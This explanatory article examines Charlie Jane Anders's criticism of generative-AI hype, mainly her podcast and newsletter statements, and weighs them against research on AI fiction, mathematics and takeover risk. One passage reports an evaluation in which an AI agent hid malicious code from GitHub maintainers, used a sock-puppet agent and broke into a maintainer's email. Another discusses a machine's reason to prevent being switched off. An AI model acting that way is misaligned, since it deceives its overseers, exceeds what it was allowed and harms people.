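# Charlie Jane Anders on generative-AI hype and its effects on writers

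## Who Charlie Jane Anders is and where the statements on AI appear

Charlie Jane Anders is an American science fiction and fantasy author, critic and podcaster. Since early 2023 she has argued publicly that much of the talk about generative AI is hype, meaning claims about what AI does or will soon do that go beyond the evidence, especially when they help to sell it. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other media after learning patterns from large collections of existing work. Anders makes much of this argument in conversation with Annalee Newitz, a science journalist and novelist, so it is important to distinguish their statements.

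### Career

Anders was a founding editor of io9, a science fiction website, according to Story Behind the Story's *Charlie Jane Anders* (2025). Newitz co-founded the site, according to the hosts' biographies at Our Opinions Are Correct. Anders's novel *All the Birds in the Sky* won the Nebula, Locus and Crawford awards. Her later books include *The City in the Middle of the Night*, the young-adult *Unstoppable* trilogy and *Lessons in Magic and Disaster* (2025), about a graduate student who teaches her mother magic. Her short stories have appeared in *Asimov's*, *Lightspeed* and *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, so she knows the magazine market as a contributor.

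Anders's nonfiction book *Never Say You Can't Survive* is closely relevant to the subject. It explains "how to use creative writing to get through hard times," in the words of Uncanny Magazine's *Charlie Jane Anders* page. If writing benefits the writer, then having a machine produce the text loses part of the value of writing, however good the text is.

Anders was reviewing science fiction and fantasy for the *Washington Post* as of October 2025. She also writes a newsletter, *Happy Dancing*, which mixes essays with book news and music recommendations. One of its essays, *I Still Miss My Luddite Web Browser* (Anders, 2025), describes her lifelong habit of adopting technology late, which began long before ChatGPT. She kept using a text-only web browser, and later a flip phone held together with duct tape.

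Anders and Newitz host *Our Opinions Are Correct*, a listener-funded podcast about science fiction and society. By 2023 it had won three Hugo Awards and had nearly a million downloads, according to a press release that Podnews published as *Silicon Valley vs. Science Fiction*. The release, which was itself promotional, announced a series that would cover how tech companies misread science fiction "to create marketing hype" and reveal "extremely unsavory underpinnings" of Silicon Valley's AI philosophy. Anders earns a living from the kind of work that generative AI imitates, and she has no AI product to sell.

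### How the software works, and four terms

ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that set off the argument, runs on a large language model (LLM). *A.I. Isn't People*, published in Today in Tabs, quotes a good description of such a model: "a monumental pile of small numbers." Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model combines these with its own stored numbers, called parameters, of which a large model has billions. It then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. After "The captain opened the", "airlock" might get a probability of 0.25 and "metaphysics" one close to zero.

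In the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and score each prediction against the token that actually comes next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If that token is "airlock" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the penalty is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. At 0.5 the penalty is about 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this a huge number of times. The model picks up grammar and facts about airlocks to the extent that they help with prediction, without anyone entering them by hand.

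After this stage, a model continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of competing answers and, in newer models, on math or programming problems whose results software can check. The finished model writes by picking a token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and running the whole calculation again for the next token.

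In February 2023 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a compressed copy of the web, and Newitz soon took up the comparison on the podcast. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a photocopier at a German construction company. The original floor plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. A compressed copy can look perfectly sharp and still be wrong. The comparison fits the first stage of a chatbot's training and the confident falsehoods that people complained about in 2023. It fits the later stages less well, since those reward correct or useful answers rather than resemblance to the web.

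Generative AI is one branch of machine learning, in which software learns from data. Other branches sort, score or predict. A spam filter, for example, classifies messages rather than writing them. The label "AI" covers all of this and more. Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), pointed out to KQED that people also apply it to systems that decide who gets social services and to the recommendation feeds of TikTok and Instagram.

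In *Do Witchcraft, Fuck AI*, Anders (2026) accepts machine learning for "sorting through large data sets and streamlining coding tasks," but rejects chatbots that flatter their users and art that comes out of statistics. She distinguishes between uses, which doesn't quite match the technical boundary between kinds of software, because the leading coding assistants of 2026 are large language models, like the chatbots.

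Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI as capable as people across most tasks. OpenAI's definition, which Newitz read out on the podcast in 2023, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Anders tends to use the term differently. In the same conversation, she did not distinguish AGI from "strong AI" or self-awareness, and she objected that OpenAI's definition leaves out original ideas, wants and dreams. A system could meet that definition without having an inner life, so when Anders says that AGI is nowhere near and a company says that it is close, they may be talking about different things.

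Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend or value. These can differ, since a system may do exactly what its owner intends while the owner's values are terrible. Most of Anders and Newitz's objections concern whose values count.

### The statements in order

These are the main public statements, with the medium of each:

- **March 9, 2023, podcast episode.** Our Opinions Are Correct's *Silicon Valley vs. Science Fiction* is about ChatGPT and the way AI companies borrow from novels. The hosts recorded it in February.
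- **March 28, 2023, guest interview.** Anders and Newitz discussed the same theme on Techdirt's *Sci-Fi & Silicon Valley*.
- **September 2023, podcast episode.** Our Opinions Are Correct's *The Creativity Fallacy* deals with authorship and, with the writer and professor Mary Anne Mohanraj as guest, with students' use of ChatGPT.
- **February 19, 2024, livestream.** Anders and Newitz were guests on *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a DAIR Institute podcast on which Hanna and the linguist Emily M. Bender take apart AI claims.
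- **March 2024, podcast episode.** In Our Opinions Are Correct's *Episode 149*, Bender and Hanna returned the visit to discuss the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a judge try to tell a machine from a person in typed conversation.
- **June 27, 2025, newsletter.** The essay on late adoption contains a passing dismissal of generative AI.
- **November 2025, on stage.** Anders answered questions about AI while accepting an award from the Arthur C. Clarke Foundation.
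- **May 29, 2026, newsletter.** *Do Witchcraft, Fuck AI* is the fullest statement in Anders's own written words.

The earliest dated statement found is the episode of March 9, 2023, a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. An undated Science Friday radio segment with Anders as a guest, "Imagining The Future Of AI," may be older, because the show's listing identifies her by a 2019 novel. If it dates from around then, it predates the current argument about chatbots.

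### How much a remark can bear

The podcast episodes are prepared discussions. Newitz researched the first one and lists nineteen references in the notes to *Silicon Valley vs. Science Fiction*, so listeners can check the facts. For example, Anders said on air in February that investment in AI had risen 425% to $2.1 billion "this year alone," but the notes give those figures for the past year.

Knowing who prepared an episode does not show who holds which opinion. Newitz handed Anders passages to read aloud, including a long one in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares machine workers with slaves, so Bostrom's words appear under Anders's name in the transcript, just before she attacks them. Newitz also made the episode's best-known argument, that companies' warnings of an AI apocalypse are a form of marketing. Anders said "Yeah" and then added a different explanation, that people who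 believe AGI is inevitable will feel they had better be the ones to build it carefully. Newitz leads the September episode too, and Anders's most developed point there is a question to Mohanraj about whether beginners who let ChatGPT write their fight scenes will miss the practice they need. She calls her own position "very purist and work ethic," and it would be unfair to quote it as settled doctrine.

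The February 2024 livestream is a weaker source. Four people commented on documents as they appeared on screen, with interruptions from the audience chat and an improvised song about a rat. Anders lost a thought in mid-sentence. She also tried out "the most positive interpretation" of a Pentagon research program that she opposes outright, and a clip of that passage alone would mislead. Her remark that AI art is only ever "bad derivative garbage" came in the last minutes, in reaction to an advertisement for an image generator. Such remarks show her attitude well but are poor evidence of her exact position. Small errors are also common in live talk. In the March 2024 episode, Anders dated ELIZA, an early chatbot, to the early 1970s, and Bender and Hanna corrected this to the 1960s.

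Anders's newsletters are the best source for her own views, because she wrote them alone and could revise them before sending. They are still personal essays, with jokes and a closing slogan, and they cite almost no evidence for their case against AI. The May 2026 essay is also the source for what she said at the Clarke Foundation event, which she was recalling half a year later.

The dates of these statements also matter, because both the software and Anders's judgment of it have changed. In March 2023 she called ChatGPT "a really nifty application that has a bunch of really useful uses," while denying that it could think. By May 2026 the software was much stronger but her judgment was harsher. She held that the technology "cannot and will not replace or even meaningfully supplement human beings," with the exceptions for data and code. The hosts replayed the 2023 episode on September 4,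 2025, according to the listing for Newitz (2025), *Silicon Valley vs. Science Fiction*. The replay filled a summer break, so it suggests that they had not disowned the episode but is little evidence that they had reviewed each claim in it.

### What evidence the claims call for

Some of Anders's criticisms concern what companies say. Testing these requires comparing the companies' dated statements with what their products could do at the time and what they did later. Anders's own forecasts can also be checked against the later record. Her claim that the software "cannot and will not" supplement or replace human beings is a very broad forecast. Well-documented cases of the software giving people substantial help, outside the uses she exempts, would refute the part about supplementing them. Testing the part about replacing them requires figures on jobs, pay and output.

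In June 2025 Anders wrote that hardly anybody she knew was using generative AI. That may well be true, but only a survey could show whether it holds for writers in general, and the results would depend on who answered and what counted as use.

Her claims about fiction are harder to test. Researchers can give readers stories without naming the author and ask which ones a machine wrote and which they prefer, but the results cannot settle whether art requires intention, as Anders holds, because that dispute is about what the word "art" should mean. The worry about lost practice is a claim about learning, which can be tested. A study could follow beginners who write with the tool and beginners who write without it, then compare what each group can do unaided.

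The best records of harm to working writers come from sources other than Anders's own statements. Magazines that accept stories from anyone, with no agent or invitation required, can count how many machine-written ones arrive. That count measures the burden on editors, but it is weak evidence of what authors earn. On the use of books as training data, court rulings are stronger evidence than the complaints that open lawsuits, because a complaint establishes only what the plaintiffs allege.

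## Company claims about AI, read against science fiction

The March 2023 episode of Our Opinions Are Correct opens with two products that borrow from dystopias. Meta took its metaverse from the novel *Snow Crash*, and the makers of the meal replacement Soylent took its name from *Soylent Green*. Anders argued that companies use science fiction "retroactively to spruce up and justify their products and designs." Companies strip a story of its complications when they turn it into a business plan, then use what is left to help sell "substandard AI products" and excuse terrible working conditions.

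Her main example was OpenAI, whose promises she and Newitz compared with the Culture, the civilization in Iain M. Banks's novels where superintelligent machines look after humans and nobody lacks anything. Newitz played a 2021 interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, looked forward to machine intelligence "at a marginal cost of zero or very close to it." Anders summed this up as "unlimited rice pudding."

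The resemblance is real, but the episode's own evidence is against "retroactively." Altman gave that interview well before ChatGPT came out, and Anders also read aloud from a 2015 blog post in which Altman speculated that human intelligence might emerge from a few algorithms and a lot of computing power. So the grand vision came before the product. A weaker criticism remains, which is that a company can sincerely hold an ambition for years and still use it to make this year's product look bigger than it is.

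### The chatbot and the promise

More specifically, Anders complained that AI companies "try to maintain that ambiguity" between the chatbot they have and the AGI they expect. Newitz credited Emily Bender with noticing that Altman would describe a future scenario as if it were already happening and later concede that it was a scenario. Newitz also cited guidance from February 2023, the month of the recording, in which the US Federal Trade Commission told companies to stop exaggerating what their AI products do. The regulator shared the general worry, but its guidance was not a finding against OpenAI.

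Anders granted that ChatGPT and the image generators "can do things that seem just miraculous," and applied the phrase "pure hype" only to the idea that a machine able to think for itself, like HAL in *2001*, was close. Newitz went further and said that ChatGPT was "not even remotely headed toward" AGI. That forecast has held up much worse than Anders's description of ChatGPT as it was in early 2023.

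She also found something sinister in OpenAI's definition of AGI by "economically valuable work." If economic value is what makes someone a person, she asked, does a human who contributes nothing to the economy still have rights? But the definition only sets a bar for machines, and a company can judge machines by the jobs they do without judging people the same way. Her objection is stronger as a point about purpose, because a company that wants to outperform humans at paid work has announced that it expects its machines to take over that work.

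The Bostrom passage on machine workers disturbed Anders for a similar reason. Bostrom argues that a slave and a free laborer on subsistence wages both end up with nothing to spare, so the difference between them probably matters little. Anders replied that a slave can't change jobs or choose how to live. Her reply doesn't refute his comparison of incomes, but it is a good answer to his claim that the difference matters little.

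### Paperclips and literal orders

Newitz then described two of Bostrom's thought experiments. In one, a factory manager tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth into paperclips. In the other, someone asks the AI to make them smile, and it takes control of their facial muscles. Anders objected that neither machine sounded intelligent, because an intelligent being "would not interpret things so literally."

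Bostrom (2012) had already argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to an end. There are a few exceptions, such as a very unintelligent system, which might not have the memory to hold very complex goals.

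*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book, applies this to the smile example. The machine can correctly infer what the person meant, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what people mean. Its developers made the mistake when they set that goal, so a more intelligent machine would only pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "intelligent", which Anders uses for something that includes common sense and some consideration for others. The paperclip machine isn't intelligent in that sense, but it could still be dangerous. Bostrom claims only that such a machine is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the guide quotes at length, agrees that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" and concludes that a clever machine would have no reason to want power. Bostrom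 answers that almost any long-range goal supplies a reason. A machine can't make paperclips after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't value its own survival.

A case from 2026 gives some support to both Anders and Bostrom. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a lecture by Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training models on people's ratings. Christiano described a safety evaluation that the UK AI Security Institute ran on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete its assigned challenge. When the code's maintainers got in the way, it hid what it had done, set up a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and back its request, and broke into a maintainer's email. This deception took a fair grasp of what the maintainers would accept, not a naive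 misreading of an order, so Anders was right to doubt that capable machines would be so literal-minded. But Bostrom's point was that a machine can understand what people want without acting on it, and this agent did just that.

### Long odds and sincere warnings

Anders also compared Bostrom's reasoning to Pascal's wager, a comparison she took from an article in *Technology Review*. Pascal argued that it is prudent to act as if God exists, since even a tiny chance of hell outweighs any earthly sacrifice. If the loss is infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero, such as Anders's example of 0.0001, still gives an infinite loss. She gave the classic rejoinder that other religions might be true instead, and that nobody can prepare for every unlikely catastrophe.

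This is a good objection to arguments that depend on tiny odds, but it doesn't work when the odds are substantial. According to Field, Christiano told his Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." Christiano's estimate for the coming year, reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is a thousand times the odds in Anders's example. People buy insurance against much smaller risks without relying on Pascal's argument.

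The 10% is still one expert's judgment, since there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a rate. Christiano's definition of a takeover is also demanding. In the lecture, as quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, it means that AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person against the US military. Someone who finds this far-fetched can reasonably say that 10% is much too high, but that requires an argument about the technology, which the comparison with Pascal doesn't supply.

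Anders read out OpenAI's statement that it would treat the risks of AGI as existential, and paraphrased it as an admission that the product might end humanity, followed by a recommendation to use it. Newitz explained this puzzle by saying that "the paranoia is the marketing." Anders added a familiar plot, in which "we create the monster, but then we tame the monster," and said that people who think AGI is inevitable will want to build it responsibly.

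If Newitz is right that the warnings are advertising, they should come mainly from people with something to sell, and they shouldn't include advice that would hurt sales. If Anders is right that people believe what they are saying, some warnings should come from outside the companies, and some of the advice should be bad for business.

By late 2026 the evidence fit sincere belief better. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's AI possible and who left Google in 2023, told the Toronto audience that he had spent his career assuming smarter-than-human networks would be good. He now says that nobody knows how to keep them under control, which a scientist promoting a product would be unlikely to say about his life's work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants academics to press the companies on "pacing AI progress"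 and on preventing a catastrophe.

Christiano is a less independent witness because he recently joined OpenAI's board, though Patel (2026) notes in *Paul Christiano* that he was speaking as a private citizen. He advises the labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, which would be an unlikely way to market OpenAI. Newitz could be right about some corporate statements, since companies may well repeat a sincere warning because it makes their products sound powerful, but the marketing theory fails to explain the warnings in general.

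### Whose values

Anders made a stronger point when she asked whose values an aligned AI would have. Newitz had found a post in which OpenAI acknowledged that someone must decide this but put off the decision. Anders found it absurd to call alignment a question of human survival and then postpone the discussion of values. She doubted that the "relatively non-diverse population of Silicon Valley" would choose on behalf of every human culture.

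Bostrom had suggested in a 2015 talk that an AI could learn what people value, so programmers wouldn't have to list those values. Anders replied that a machine learning freely from the internet would learn a lot of racism, and that ChatGPT already needed crude filters. She cited *Time*'s report on workers in Kenya who earned about $1.30 to $2 an hour making the chatbot less toxic. She overstated one detail when she said the process was "not automated at all." The workers labeled samples of abusive text, and OpenAI used the labels to train software that did the filtering. Her point that people did this unpleasant work for very little pay still holds.

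Alignment researchers would reply that getting a system to adopt anyone's values at all is an earlier problem. Patel describes Christiano's aim as a superintelligence that does what people ask in the way they mean it. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. If he is right, even perfect agreement on values would be of little use today, because nobody could reliably build those values into a machine. But this is a reason to work on both problems, because once a method works, whoever controls the system can choose its values, and it will be late to start asking who that should be.

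On the February 2024 livestream, Anders objected to writing ethics as an algorithm, saying that moral judgment also depends on circumstances and empathy. She said the only ethical approach to autonomous weapons is not to use them. Newitz thought the military should drop the word "ethics" and say it wants accuracy and little collateral damage.

### The chatbot as a shield

Near the end of that livestream, Anders said that people talk a lot about the corporate fantasy of replacing workers and too little about the fantasy of escaping blame. She argued that a company could put an AI between itself and its customers as a "non human shield." Customers would blame the AI, which can't compensate anyone, and the company would have "maximum power zero accountability."

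The occasion was a ruling from five days earlier, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website that day. According to the website's chatbot, a customer could claim the reduced bereavement fare after traveling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words," but the airline would not refund the difference.

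Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" that in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers had no duty to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

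The case fits Anders's description closely, but it is limited evidence for her claim about motives. Air Canada raised the defense after a customer complained, which doesn't show that it installed the chatbot so that it could use that defense. The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers's reading of an argument that the airline never explained. Moffatt used the chatbot almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the software, so it may not have been generative AI. That possibility helps Anders in one respect, since a company can try to shift responsibility to bad software as easily as to good software.

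Anders welcomed the ruling but worried that in one, five or ten years a gullible judge would accept the same defense. The worry is fair, because a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. The law leans her way, though. The legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada: A Misrepresentation by an AI Chatbot* (2024) treats the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases, in which people were liable for their pre-programmed automated tools. Alex Hanna answered her with a less comforting example from Arizona, where prosecutors charged the safety driver, an employee, instead of the company after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018.

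### What the software can do, and whether it is aware

In June 2025 Anders listed generative AI with the metaverse, cryptocurrencies and "assorted web3 crap" as things that Silicon Valley was begging people to adopt. She said she took no pleasure in refusing them, because hardly anybody she knew was using them and the enthusiasts were "utter clowns." Her friends' habits were a poor guide to the wider world, where more than a billion people now use AI. That doesn't prove the technology is good for anyone, but generative AI no longer belongs on a list of products that the public declined.

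In May 2026, Anders said that the technology "cannot and will not" replace or meaningfully supplement people. This is a claim about capability, and mathematics is a good test of it because mathematicians can check a proof no matter who or what produced it. Mathematics also falls outside the two uses that Anders accepts, data sorting and coding.

Some of the evidence was available before she wrote. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone then began trying them.

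In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had posed to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and 27% settled special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so most of the work was proving general statements. On November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls current systems "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems."

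Alpöge's proof is a very clear case of a machine supplementing a human being. Anders might reply that mathematics is what she calls "computer shit," which computers have always been good at. But a few years ago these models couldn't reliably multiply, and if the category grows to include whatever computers learn to do, her verdict can never be wrong. In 2023 she set a more demanding standard, saying that groundbreaking thought takes intuition, cleverness and depth, and that she saw no evidence of these in the software. The proofs are groundbreaking by any ordinary measure, however the machine produced them. No public response from Anders to these results has turned up.

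Anders could fairly ask what good the results do. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that AI has probably sped up mathematics but that the value of the extra work is hard to measure. These are reasons for caution about the size of the benefit, but they don't justify the word "cannot." The other half of the verdict, about replacing people, is still open. A machine that proves theorems has taken over part of a mathematician's work, but Aaronson wants to keep human understanding at the center of the field.

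In 2023 Anders distinguished two ideas of intelligence. If intelligence means processing more complex information, she said, "we're moving towards AI." If it needs a spark of self-awareness, some sense of an "I," then "we're not even playing in that area." The mathematics results bear only on the first idea, because no theorem can show that a machine is self-aware.

Conversation is poor evidence of awareness too. In the 2024 episode of Our Opinions Are Correct about the Turing test, Anders said that she grew up expecting the test to be a great milestone and now found it "ridiculously easy to pass," since people had taken even ELIZA for a person. That conclusion was hasty, because in Turing's version, as Bender had just explained, the judge questions a human and a machine and must decide which is the human, while ELIZA's users had no human to compare it with. But Anders then asked why anyone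 should treat fluent language as the mark of intelligence, and Bender agreed that people tend to imagine a mind behind fluent text. Bender advised building systems for particular uses and testing how well they work there.

Anders's doubts about machine awareness may well be right, but they can't support her doubts about what machines will do. The agent in the GitHub case didn't need a sense of "I" to break into a maintainer's email, and Christiano defines a takeover without mentioning consciousness.

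## Whether a machine can write fiction

Anders's case against machine-written fiction began as a defense of books. Near the end of the February 2024 livestream, Bender read aloud a post by the technologist Peter Wang, who predicted that people would stop publishing books and instead publish "thunks", nuggets of thought that software could adapt to what each reader already knew.

Anders said that AI zealots always think this way. They treat the idea of a book as what matters and the execution as an afterthought, so to them George Orwell's *1984* amounts to "surveillance bad, Big Brother scary," plus some rats. She also thought Wang had misunderstood reading. Two people who read the same novel already have different experiences, because each pictures the words differently, so a book doesn't need software to make it personal. Newitz added that a book is a human telling other humans about human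 stuff, and that automatic generation would ruin its purpose.

Anders is right that a summary of Orwell is a poor substitute for Orwell. But a chatbot user typically supplies a premise, and the software writes the sentences, which are the execution. If execution is what makes a book worth reading, the user has contributed the less valuable part. The software's sentences could still be good, though, and readers can judge that for themselves.

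### Intention

Anders also argues that generated work isn't art, whatever its quality. Commenting on an advertisement for a tool that generates "AI art" in the style of the performance artist Marina Abramović, she said that art implies "some kind of intentionality" and something personal, and that generated work has neither.

She had been more cautious in *The Creativity Fallacy*, a September 2023 episode of Our Opinions Are Correct, where Newitz gave her a short history of literary theory. In 1946 the critics Wimsatt and Beardsley argued in "The Intentional Fallacy" that readers should find a poem's meaning in the text and ignore what the author says about it. Roland Barthes followed in the late 1960s with "The Death of the Author." Newitz thought later theorists, who saw meaning as arbitrary, had in a way anticipated AI creativity.

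Anders said she kind of loved this theory and kind of hated it. She disliked the idea that authors are a special class of people. But taken to its extreme, the theory implies that fridge magnets thrown in the air would mean as much as a sentence somebody worked on for an hour. She held that nobody, including the author, gets to settle what a book means. She also resented the internet etiquette of the 2000s, which forbade authors to explain what they had been trying to do.

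These views are compatible. Even if the author isn't the final authority on a book's meaning, it can still matter that someone meant something by it. The recipient of a love letter may misread it completely, but would feel cheated to learn that nobody had written it. But it doesn't follow that text written without intention must be bad. Anders conflated the two claims on the livestream when she called AI art derivative garbage.

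### Four objects and thirty seconds

The September episode began with an experiment that annoyed Newitz. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) gave 256 people 30 seconds per object to think of original uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. Divergent thinking means coming up with many answers instead of the single correct one. Three chatbots (ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Copy.ai) did the same task in 11 sessions each. The chatbots would otherwise have given more and longer answers than people, so the researchers told them how many ideas to give and limited each to three words.

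Software scored each answer by the "semantic distance" between the object and the proposed use, which ranges from 0 to 2 and is higher when their meanings are less alike. Six briefly trained people also rated each answer from 1 to 5, without knowing that some came from chatbots.

The chatbots did better than people on average, with a semantic distance of 0.95 versus 0.91 and a rating of 2.91 versus 2.47. The best answers usually came from people, and the raters scored a chatbot above the best human only for the box. People also gave the worst answers. In 7% of human attempts, even the best idea scored below 2, which never happened with a chatbot.

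Newitz raised most of the objections on the podcast, calling semantic distance an arbitrary measure of creativity and saying that not everyone can be creative in 30 seconds for a few dollars. Newitz also complained that the researchers discounted illogical answers, which the raters gave the lowest score, since one person's confusion may be another person's creativity. Anders objected that creativity needs a context. If someone handed her a candle, she would want to know "what's my scenario here?" She also guessed that the people with illogical answers were just less articulate, but she had no evidence for this.

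Newitz was partly right about the time limit. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated the experiment with a different time limit and different instructions, because its authors thought the original had put people at a disadvantage. The chatbots still scored higher on average, but their best answers no longer beat the best human answers by a significant margin. Anders's objection applies to both versions. A novelist who puts a candle in a scene has a character and a reason for it to be there, and a three-word answer shows very little about whether a person or a chatbot can write that scene.

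In the same episode, Anders said she used to hate the claim that every story has already been told, but she had mellowed. She now thought that writers float in "a sea of ideas" and rework what passes through them. If so, generated fiction can't be faulted just for being "derivative" in the sense of being built from earlier work. The complaint has to be that the software adds nothing fresh. Newitz suggested that one thing people add is a way to make a familiar idea respond to new historical circumstances.

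### Blind readings

In August 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a blind test in Anders's own genre. He posted eight fantasy stories of about 350 words on his blog, some by established authors and some by AI, and asked visitors to rate each one and guess its origin. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, they couldn't reliably tell the difference and preferred the AI stories. Lawrence (2025) called the result "a huge shock" and hoped that AI would stop improving in the arts very soon. However, his readers chose to take part, and eight very short stories are a small sample of human or AI fiction.

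Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University recruited far more readers for *Bot or not*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults took part in the published version of their first study, each reading one of six stories, three by people and three by AI. The researchers told half the readers that a human had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had. Readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings when they believed the author was human. In two further studies, 905 people read both kinds of story and guessed which was which no better than chance. Self-described experts on AI did better, but self-described experts on literature did not. The large number of readers makes the ratings of these six stories fairly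 reliable, but three stories of each kind are too few to represent human and machine fiction in general.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies in which ordinary readers preferred AI text even to top writers' work, while literary experts preferred professionals' work. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested both groups in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They asked writers from leading US creative-writing programs and three AI models for passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie. Then 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

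When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers leaned toward the AI passages on writing quality. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors by training it further on each one's complete works. After that, both groups preferred the AI passages. The estimated chance of choosing the AI passage for quality was 58% for trained readers and 70% for general readers. Fine-tuning had removed giveaways such as a high density of clichés, and a detection program that caught 97% of the earlier AI passages caught only 3% of the new ones. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that expert writers who found they had preferred the AI's work went through an "identity crisis."

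This is strong evidence against calling the machine's prose "garbage," at least for short passages, because people who write for a living, or hope to, preferred it when they didn't know a machine had written it. The models date from 2024, so the result may understate what current software can do. However, general readers' agreement about quality in the first round was only 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers, so "readers prefer AI" describes an average of very different tastes.

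The word "derivative" holds up better, because the task was imitation. A passage succeeded partly by sounding like Atwood, and the human competitors had to imitate her too. In a fair test of originality, both sides would write work of their own, and readers who know the genre well would judge what was new in it.

A 450-word passage also can't show whether the software can sustain characters and a plot for hundreds of pages, as a novel must. The closest evidence is on translation. For *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 avid readers compared human and AI translations of excerpts about 30 pages long. They chose the human version after 19 of 30 uninterrupted readings, which could be chance, and in 522 of 772 close comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance. This suggests that careful reading may reveal weaknesses in the AI versions, but a human author had invented the story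 in both, so the study doesn't show whether AI can write a novel.

### What a preference can settle

A blind preference counts as evidence of quality because the reader has only the words to go on. For the same reason, it doesn't address the argument from intention, because the experimenter has hidden whether anyone meant anything by the story, which is the fact Anders thinks is important.

Experiments that change the authorship label come closer to her point. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who gave lower ratings to writing when they thought a machine had produced it. But in *Know Your Author* (2026), a smaller study of short fiction, the labels made no reliable difference. Appel, Malecki and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI label made readers less absorbed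 in contemporary stories. The effect was smaller for science fiction, the genre Anders writes, which weakens the support for her hope that readers will care whether a machine wrote a story.

Many readers seem to care who wrote a story, but that doesn't show whether they should. Their lower ratings might be prejudice, since the words are the same, or they might be reasonable. Mohanraj, the guest on the September episode, pointed out that people still go to concerts to hear a human pianist play Bach, even though a machine can play the same piece. Someone who reads for company, or to learn how another person sees the world, loses something when no person wrote the story, however good the prose is.

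### Magic, technology and surprise

In May 2026 Anders discussed the subject using Arthur C. Clarke's Third Law, which holds that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. She called the law a tautology, because "sufficiently advanced" just means advanced enough to look like magic. She also called it false, because the people who built the technology could tell it from magic.

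Clarke's law can't be both a tautology and false, because a tautology is always true. The law can also be sensibly read to mean that technology can get so far beyond an observer's understanding that the observer can't tell it from magic. The builders are no exception. But Anders mainly objects to people using the law to belittle fantasy. They insist that the magic in a story about wizards must be science that the characters are too ignorant to recognize, which makes fantasy a minor branch of science fiction. She thinks Clarke meant to give writers of "hard" science fiction permission to include things that nobody can explain.

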